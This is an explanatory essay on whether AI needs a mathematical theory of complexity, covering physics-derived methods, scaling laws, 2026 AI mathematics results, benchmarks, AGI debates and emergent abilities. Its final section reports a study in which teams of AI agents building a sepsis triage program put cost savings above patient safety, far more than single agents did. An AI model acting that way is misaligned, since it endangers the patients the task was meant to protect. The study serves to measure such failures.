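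Muon, a training method from 2024, draws more on theory. Ordinary gradient descent often changes a table of weights mainly in a few directions. Muon makes the change similar in size in all directions, an idea related to mathematical work on how to measure the size of a change to a network. Its developers tested it in public contests to train small models quickly. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, with a version of Muon, but had to add a correction because some numbers inside the network grew too large.

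In April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They are among the people most hopeful about a theory of deep learning, so they had little reason to understate theory's influence. They list exceptions, including scaling laws, which help developers decide how to divide their computing power, and ways to find good training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

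## What the mathematics of complex systems has given machine learning

The science of complex systems has helped AI, even though theory plays little part in the daily training of networks. Some well-known methods came from physicists' models of many interacting parts, and physicists have also helped to explain why very deep networks can learn. It is less clear whether engineers needed the physics or could have reached the same ideas in other ways.

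### Networks that settle like magnets

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that recalls memories in much the way that a magnetic material settles into a stable state. Each unit has a state s, which is +1 or −1, and a weight w connects each pair of units. The whole network has an energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of units, i and j. To store a single pattern, set the weight between two units to +1 if they have the same state in the pattern and to −1 if they differ. The units then update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its weighted input. No update can raise the energy, so the network must eventually stop changing.

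Suppose four units store the pattern + + − −. Each of the six pairs contributes −1, so the pattern has an energy of −6. If one unit has the wrong sign, its three pairs contribute +1 each instead, and the energy is 0. The other three units push the wrong one back, which returns the energy to −6 and repairs the damaged memory without a central controller.

In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the physics of disordered magnets to calculate how many random patterns a Hopfield network can store. The limit is about 0.14 patterns per unit, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units, and beyond it recall breaks down abruptly. This is a quantitative law of a self-organising system. But the engineer Shun'ichi Amari had described similar networks in 1972 without the comparison to magnets, so the physics mattered more for analysing them than for inventing them.

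Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added chance to Hopfield's network in the 1980s. In their Boltzmann machine, a state with energy E occurs with probability

P = e^(−E/T) / Z

where T is a temperature and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use the same formula for gases and magnets, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If T is 1, a state whose energy is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as likely. The formula leads to a simple learning rule. The weight between two units rises if they agree more often when the machine is shown data than when it runs freely, and falls if they agree less often.

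The rule also works for hidden units, but the machine must run for a long time before each adjustment. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues used a restricted version of the machine to prepare deep networks one layer at a time, which helped revive interest in neural networks. Within a few years, researchers with more data and better starting weights found they could skip this stage.

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Boltzmann machine's learning rule depends on statistical physics, but today's language models use neither Boltzmann machines nor Hopfield's original network. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words, has the same form as an update in a modern kind of Hopfield network. The transformer had been designed three years earlier without relying on this connection.

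### Images from noise

Diffusion models, which generate many of today's AI images, owe more to physics. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues derived the method from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that have not settled into equilibrium. They started with real images and repeatedly added a little random noise. If each step keeps 98% of the image's variance, about two billionths of it remains after 1,000 steps. A network learns to undo the steps one by one, and can then turn fresh noise into a new image.

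In the physics of diffusion, a process run backwards has the same mathematical form as one run forwards if the steps are small enough. A network can therefore learn to reverse the process by estimating only the average and spread of a bell curve at each step, instead of producing a whole image at once. To score the network, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared the probabilities of the forward and backward paths, an idea they took partly from Jarzynski's relation between work and free energy.

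The early images were not very good. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel improved them greatly by training the network to predict the added noise, and improved them further by ignoring the weights that the theory gives to errors at different steps. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had meanwhile reached almost the same method from statistics, although they too generated images with an equation that physicists devised for particles jostled by molecules. Since 2022 engineers have also used flow matching, which trains a network to move from noise to an image along a simple path and needs no thermodynamics. So diffusion models originally came from physics, but people could have found something like them without it.

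### A program built on free energy

Friston's free-energy principle has also inspired working programs. One of them, AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network or gradient descent. It groups the pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and describes their movements with a small set of rules for, say, falling or bouncing. It also learns which events, such as a collision, make an object switch from one rule to another. After every frame it revises its model to reduce variational free energy. It adds a component when nothing in the model fits what happened, and every 500 frames it looks for components to merge.

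Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two strong deep-learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games. Each program had only 10,000 steps to learn each game. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206 on average, compared with 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, while BBF used 6.5 million and DreamerV3 used 420 million. The paper reports that AXIOM matched or beat both programs in every game, but AXIOM is behind both in Cross and Drive in the paper's own table of averages.

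These results are impressive for such a small program, but they may not owe much to Friston's principle. AXIOM chooses actions that should bring both rewards and information about how the game works. Without the information term, which comes from active inference, its average score rose in eight of the ten games, though most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Researchers were already using variational free energy to fit statistical models before Friston proposed the principle.

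AXIOM's knowledge of objects is a more likely reason for its success. Its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, then tested it on games made of plain coloured shapes that behave this way. They acknowledge that they hand-engineered this knowledge, and they leave harder games such as Minecraft to future work.

### Signals in deep networks

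Langton looked for an edge of chaos in cellular automata. Deep networks have one too, and researchers can calculate where it lies.

Before training, engineers give a network random weights. Suppose each unit in a layer has n inputs, and its weights have an average of zero and a variance of v/n. When the unit multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds the results, the cross terms in the squared sum cancel on average. The average squared sum is therefore v times the average squared input. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since positive and negative sums are equally likely, this removes half of the squared signal on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's squared size by v/2, and 100 layers multiply it by (v/2)¹⁰⁰:

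| v | Factor after 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The same thing happens to the slopes that backpropagation passes back through the network. If v is 1.5, the early layers receive almost no correction and cannot learn. If v is 3, the corrections are enormous. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues used this calculation, which requires only elementary statistics and no theory of chaos, to recommend a v of 2. They used that value to train a 30-layer network that had failed to learn with the usual starting weights.

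The connection with chaos came a year later, when Ben Poole and colleagues studied networks whose units can only output numbers between −1 and 1. Signals in these networks stay bounded, but small differences between them can grow. Below a critical variance, different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, while above it, almost identical inputs end up quite different. Information about the input travels furthest at the critical variance. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues used this theory to train an image classifier with 10,000 layers.

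Engineers usually manage without such precise settings. They rescale the signals with batch normalisation or a similar method, and add each layer's input to its output so that signals have a direct route through the network. The theory explains why deep networks need help of this kind, but not what they will learn.

### Scaling laws

Developers of large language models rely most on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

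L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

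A scaling law published by OpenAI in 2020 encouraged developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. Later experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that developers should increase the amount of training text just as fast as model size. Chinchilla, a model the team sized accordingly, outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times as large that had taken about the same computing power to train. A fitted formula thus changed how engineers built language models, although nobody could derive it from more basic principles.

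The formula also contained a mistake. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it badly. Their corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original figure, but the two formulas imply different designs for the same computing budget. Under the corrected formula, the best model has about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, while under the original it is smaller and has several times as many tokens per parameter. A formula can therefore predict loss well within the range of the data and still lead engineers to choose the wrong model size and amount of training data.

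### Attempts to explain the exponents

The exponents in a scaling law determine how quickly the returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.348, engineers need about seven times as many parameters to halve the part of the loss that depends on model size. Physicists can calculate the exponents of a magnet with the renormalisation group, but Simon and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings.

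Some researchers have made a start. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how the loss falls with more text from two properties of the text itself:

- Words that are further apart tell less about each other. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the connection falls roughly as n^(−β).
- The next word becomes easier to predict when more of the preceding text is known. The remaining excess uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−γ).

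In a sample of P tokens, random noise is about 1/√P. A model can detect only a connection stronger than this noise, so the distance over which it can use earlier words grows as P^(1/2β). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/2β).

For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues found a γ of 0.325 and a β of 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed reasonably well with results from training small models. The researchers could not get γ by counting words, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests involved connections over only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can use more than 100,000.

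In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose instead that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They argue that the exponents for text and model size are both close to 1/3. The exponent for text, according to them, comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. When one next word is much more likely than the rest, softmax makes the slopes of the loss shrink, and this produces the power law. The values of 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to the Chinchilla data fall on either side of 1/3. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also reports exponents close to 1/3 for training time in existing language models.

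If Liu and Gore are right, scaling laws have the kind of universality found in magnets and fluids. The exponent for computing power would be 1/6, so halving the reducible loss would take 64 (2⁶) times as much. Engineers could still improve the coefficients by changing the data or the design.

The two accounts may describe different situations, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by a shortage of text, while Liu and Gore mainly consider models that see each piece of text about once. Other theories fit less well. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on excess loss that falls with an exponent of 1/2 in both model size and amount of text, and calls this consistent with experiments. But the exponents fitted to real models are clearly smaller, and if they continued to hold, the models' loss would eventually exceed the limit. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026),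 in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive scaling laws for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before, and note that such explanations are limited even in simple settings.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to use this measure to compare their models, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

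Scaling laws don't predict this break if computing power grows steadily. Each doubling of computing power removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so the falls should get smaller over time. But the break doesn't refute the scaling laws, because METR's graph shows loss against the date, not against computing power. A scaling law also holds only for a particular training method and similar data, and changing either can change the law.

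A critic writing as gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that METR left out the obvious explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its initial training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and newly available computing power. This guess is plausible, though gw does not present it as certain. If it is right, the sudden change in the graph reflects one company's history more than any law of learning.

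Better data and model designs can increase how much developers get from the same computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training methods and text collections from different years. At their largest budget, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 were worth a 12-fold increase in computing power, and improvements in the models were worth a 3.7-fold increase. They compared the models on fairly easy tests of ability because losses on different texts are not comparable.

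Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training, but it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on OpenAI's 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning.

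### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that a single theory is emerging from such partial results, and call it learning mechanics. It would treat training as a kind of motion, with the parameters as the things that move and the gradients as the forces on them. Like the theory of gases, it would mostly predict averages, without following every part. They give five lines of evidence:

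- **Solvable cases.** Researchers can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. In one kind, the strongest patterns in the data come first and weaker ones follow.
- **Useful limits.** Networks often become easier to analyse when theorists treat them as infinitely wide. Depending on how they scale the output, the network's internal features either barely change during training or adapt to the data.
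- **Simple laws.** Scaling laws are one example, and another concerns how sharply the error surface curves during training.
- **Settings that can be understood.** Theorists can work out how some training settings should change when a network grows.
- **Universal behaviour.** Diffusion models with different designs can turn the same noise into nearly identical images. Large vision and language models also seem to develop similar internal representations, though the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

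The law about curvature is easy to derive for one parameter. If the slope rises by a for each unit of distance from the lowest point, and each step is η times the slope, a step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa. When a network with the single parameter w learned to turn 2 into 6, a was 8 and η was 0.1, so each step cut the distance to a fifth, from 2 to 0.4 and then 0.08. If a exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here, each step overshoots by more than the last.

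When researchers train real networks on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays close to it. Nobody tunes the curvature to that value, so the process loosely resembles a sandpile building up to its critical slope. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

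The most useful result so far is a rule for adjusting the size of training steps to a network's width, the number of units in each layer. The best step size for a small network is often wrong for a large one, and finding it by trial and error on the large one takes a lot of computation. Each unit adds up inputs from the whole layer before it. With Adam, a common training method, one step changes all the weights by similar amounts, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. The total change in the sum is therefore roughly proportional to the step size times the width. Engineers can keep it constant by dividing the step size for these layers by the factor by which the width grows. If 0.01 works at a width of 256, about 0.0003 should work at 8,192.

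In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used this theory to choose settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transfer them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search for settings took only 7% as much compute as training it. The theory had led directly to a better way of building models. But Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics describes models as their width becomes infinite, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

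Some sceptics doubt that a theory exists, since researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them give quick feedback, and that other major sciences took decades to develop. Other sceptics think the solvable cases are too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small pieces are already useful, as the transfer of settings shows. Others say that researchers need a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues think they need both.

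They are less convincing about the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they thought AI was unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning by itself, and expected human experts to remain involved. Since then AI has found proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, so it is harder to be confident that it won't solve the theory of deep learning too. Their better answer is that people who oversee AI will want a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

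A deeper objection is that a theory of averages may leave out what a model can do, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues accept that other kinds of study are necessary. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and research on a model's abilities and goals to psychology. The comparison is reasonable, but biologists cannot derive most of what they know about animals from physics. If Wolfram is right that training puts together whatever pieces happen to work, the average behaviour of networks could follow exact laws while their particular abilities did not. Engineers might then be able to predict their next model's loss but not whether it could do a scientist's job.

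## Whether AI has reached human level without the theory

Nobody has a mathematical theory of complexity and self-organisation, so if human-level AI exists in December 2026, the claim that the theory must come first is false. If it doesn't exist, the question stays open.

### Famous problems in mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem, open for about 90 years, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents worked on it, each agent a copy of a model that could run programs and exchange messages with other copies. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down and others that they can. Staff used another program to collect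 each group's best ideas and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Three more results followed in November. The mathematician Tao (2026) lists them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Two are about fluids. For the third, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859.

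These proofs count against the common view, which Bennett expressed in 2025, that models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will" because people have few examples of anything novel. Nobody had published a solution to these problems for a model to learn from. A critic could reply that the models recombined known techniques. There is some evidence for this, though human mathematicians also build on known techniques. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, proved a related result in September with AI's help, and Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach that two other mathematicians had developed. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, which OpenAI denied.

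Bennett's complaint that models are inefficient has held up better. The Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 740 years to read without stopping. People also chose the problem, moved agents onto it when it looked promising and passed results between groups, so the system was not yet the independent artificial scientist Bennett has in mind.

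*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess. Today's models are much more general, but mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check whether a result is correct, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

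### Paid freelance work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measure how well AI does a wider range of work. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects it completes at least as well as the professional did, to a standard a reasonable client would accept.

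In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers made this progress in about a year without any new law of complexity.

The best agent still fails about three projects in five, but the index compares it with a specialist in each field, on a job the specialist completed successfully. Few people can do both 3D animation and mechanical engineering, so any one freelancer would probably score well below the agent's 41% on the whole set. However, the index omits much of what people do at work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. A high score would show that AI can do many kinds of computer work, but not whether it can manage a building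 site or calm an angry customer.

### Questions that people find easy

The same models sometimes fail at things that most people can do easily. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. For one question, the model had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that had no steam rising from them. For another, it had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

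The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

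Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by cause. Perception accounted for 53% of them and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture implied but did not show. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that, for 62% of its counting questions, none of the eight models in the comparison before GPT-6 Astra was added gave a correct answer in three attempts.

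People don't always do better than models on visual tasks, however. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgement, such as how many objects are near another. On these questions GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, though the comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different subsets.

In Anthropic's results, the score on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2, and the score on simulated robot tasks rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. These gains weaken the argument that the visual failures are a sign that brains have something training cannot supply, though such progress could still stop short of human level.

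### Arguments that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said so in Noema magazine in 2023, and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a fuller case in Nature in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence requires competence across many subjects, with reasonable depth in each, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like a human one. People count as generally intelligent even though no one is perfect or has mastered everything. They conclude that language models count by the same standard.

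Others count AI as human-level only if it has all the main abilities of an ordinary adult. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested for ten equally weighted abilities and gave GPT-5, then a leading model, 57% overall. It scored zero for storing long-term memories. An average can understate such a gap, since a person who formed no new memories would struggle in most jobs however well they did on the other nine abilities. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and agents can partly make up for poor memory by keeping notes.

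Two DeepMind founders also place AGI in the near future. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg.

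These people disagree more about where to set the standard than about what current models can do. If Chen and colleagues are right, the claim that AGI must wait for a theory is already false. Hassabis's standard is much higher, and most people would fail the relativity test. By a standard between the two, AI in December 2026 is above human level in some respects and below it in others. The claim that theory must come first therefore survives only for the abilities that AI still lacks.

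### Landgrebe and Smith's tests

Mastering language is one of several things that Landgrebe and Smith think no machine will do. They argue that conversations branch too quickly for anyone to collect the training data. If each remark allows 1,000 sensible replies, four successive replies can go 10¹² ways. Yet models can now pass for people in a short chat. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a person and a language model, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a humanlike character, people chose it as the person 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith also want conversations that satisfy demanding psychological needs, and a five-minute chat can't show whether a model can provide those.

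Landgrebe and Smith also say that AI cannot cope with new situations. They say that the Go program AlphaGo is not intelligent because it cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not met, and that ChatGPT can respond only to matters its training material covers. AI met this test in mathematics with the proofs of 2026. It has partly met it in computer work too, since the briefs for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index cannot be found by searching the web. Another of their examples is taking care of young children in a playground. AI has not met that test, and a model that miscounts mugs is not reliable enough to supervise children.

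Their most demanding test comes from the philosopher Max Scheler. He held that an animal behaves intelligently when it responds sensibly to a situation new to both it and its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error and independently of its earlier attempts. OpenAI's agents failed this test because they explored many approaches over several days and built on their intermediate results, but mathematicians who spent years on the same problem would fail it too.

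A model's first answer to a new question is a fairer comparison. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam, and the best models nearly always got them right on a single try, though a question about mugs is new only in its details. Whether this satisfies Scheler depends on whether training counts as trial and error. If it does, evolution presumably does too, and Landgrebe and Smith say animal intelligence results from billions of years of evolution. If only attempts at the problem itself count, models already pass on many text questions, but less reliably on pictures.

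Observing a machine's behaviour cannot settle some of Landgrebe and Smith's other objections. They say that language models understand nothing and that computers can never have a will. They also reject judging a computer's intelligence by its output, so even a machine that did every human job well would not change their minds. They may be right about understanding and will, but a machine could meet their own definition of AGI without either.

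### AI and the missing mathematics

The critics expect the mathematics of complex systems to come first and human-level AI afterwards. In 2026 AI began to produce new mathematics about fluids, whose turbulence is Landgrebe and Smith's main example. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of moving fluid. The second term on the left allows a flow to strengthen itself, while viscosity smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the strengthening can overcome the smoothing so much that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The much simpler equation dx/dt = x² shows how this can happen. If x starts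 at 1, it reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99 seconds, and becomes infinite after one second.

In OpenAI's proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit (a "blow-up") although its energy stays finite. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a blow-up can happen without any outside force. According to Tao, they first used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

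Any solution without an outside force has a copy that is half the size, moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. Suppose a flow keeps turning into a copy of itself in this way. Its speed doubles each round, but the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them take only

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

times as long as the first, so the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The energy in the shrinking region halves each round, because the square of the speed is four times as large but the volume is only an eighth.

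This is still not a theory of turbulence, which would use the equations to predict the average behaviour of ordinary turbulent flows, such as the drag in a pipe or the way energy divides among swirls of different sizes. Mathematicians can prove that a blow-up is possible with a single, specially constructed flow. The turbulence in candle smoke involves finite speeds, and the proofs don't help anyone calculate its averages. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer either way would not radically change how people model the weather or climate. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, likewise says that practical uses of the equations are unaffected.

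Even so, the proofs weaken the argument for waiting. If human-level AI does need a theory of self-organisation, AI that is below human level in other respects could help people discover it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they asked for a revolution greater than the calculus, whereas AI has so far solved problems within existing mathematics. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, for example, seems to rely on modern number theory and geometry.

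People might also struggle to use a theory that AI found. Alpöge's proof exists only as an enormous Lean program, and Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest it. If laws of complexity came in that form, somebody would have to extract the ideas before engineers could derive a design from them, unless the engineers left the design to AI as well.

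## Whether a theory is needed to predict and trust what is built

Even if engineers can build human-level AI without a theory of complexity, people may need one before they can rely on the AI. The Astral Codex Ten essay on Landgrebe and Smith's book suggests, half-jokingly, that this is the book's hidden lesson. It argues that people often build things they don't understand, but that "intelligent systems will forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees."

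Landgrebe and Smith's demand for a predictive model is more convincing as a condition for trusting a device than for building one. But people can sometimes trust a result without trusting the machine that produced it. Mathematicians can accept the Navier–Stokes proof because a computer checked every step, regardless of how OpenAI's agents found it. Most of what people want from AI, such as medical advice, comes with no such check, so they have to judge the machine itself.

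### Abilities that appear abruptly

Developers may not know what a new model can do until they have built it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, developers won't be able to foresee them by testing small models.

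Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Each row below stands for a larger model:

| Chance of getting a digit right | Average digits right, out of five | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
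|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The number of correct digits rises by one with each row. But on a test of 20 sums that gives no credit for partly correct answers, the first three models would probably get none or one right and seem unable to add, while the last would get about 12 right.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for each correct digit, the performance curves became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the jumps claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. This helps forecasting, because someone who measures accuracy digit by digit can anticipate the jump. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, and partial credit can mislead. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead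 of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

Some jumps also appear in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer on two sets of exam questions, and the scores still improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same time, including word length and vocabulary.

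*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. In its experiments, as Berti and colleagues describe them, researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on tasks such as addition, varying only the random numbers used in training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had not, even when they were scored on a continuous scale. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose smoothly. A developer could therefore forecast the odds of success, but a company that trains one enormous model could not predict whether that model would succeed.

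Other evidence favours gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of two sets of published models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, that found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. But pooling so many different models could hide a jump within any one family. Researchers have not settled the dispute, but they have become stricter about what counts as evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds when the score, the prompt and the selection of questions change, and if there is evidence of a mechanism inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues consider evidence of a mechanism essential, and think the shape of a curve cannot settle the matter by itself.

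### Groups of agents

A developer who knows what one agent does may still wrongly predict what a group will do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

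No program could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

The teams gave much less weight to safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's gap on one job was therefore a poor guide to its gap on another.

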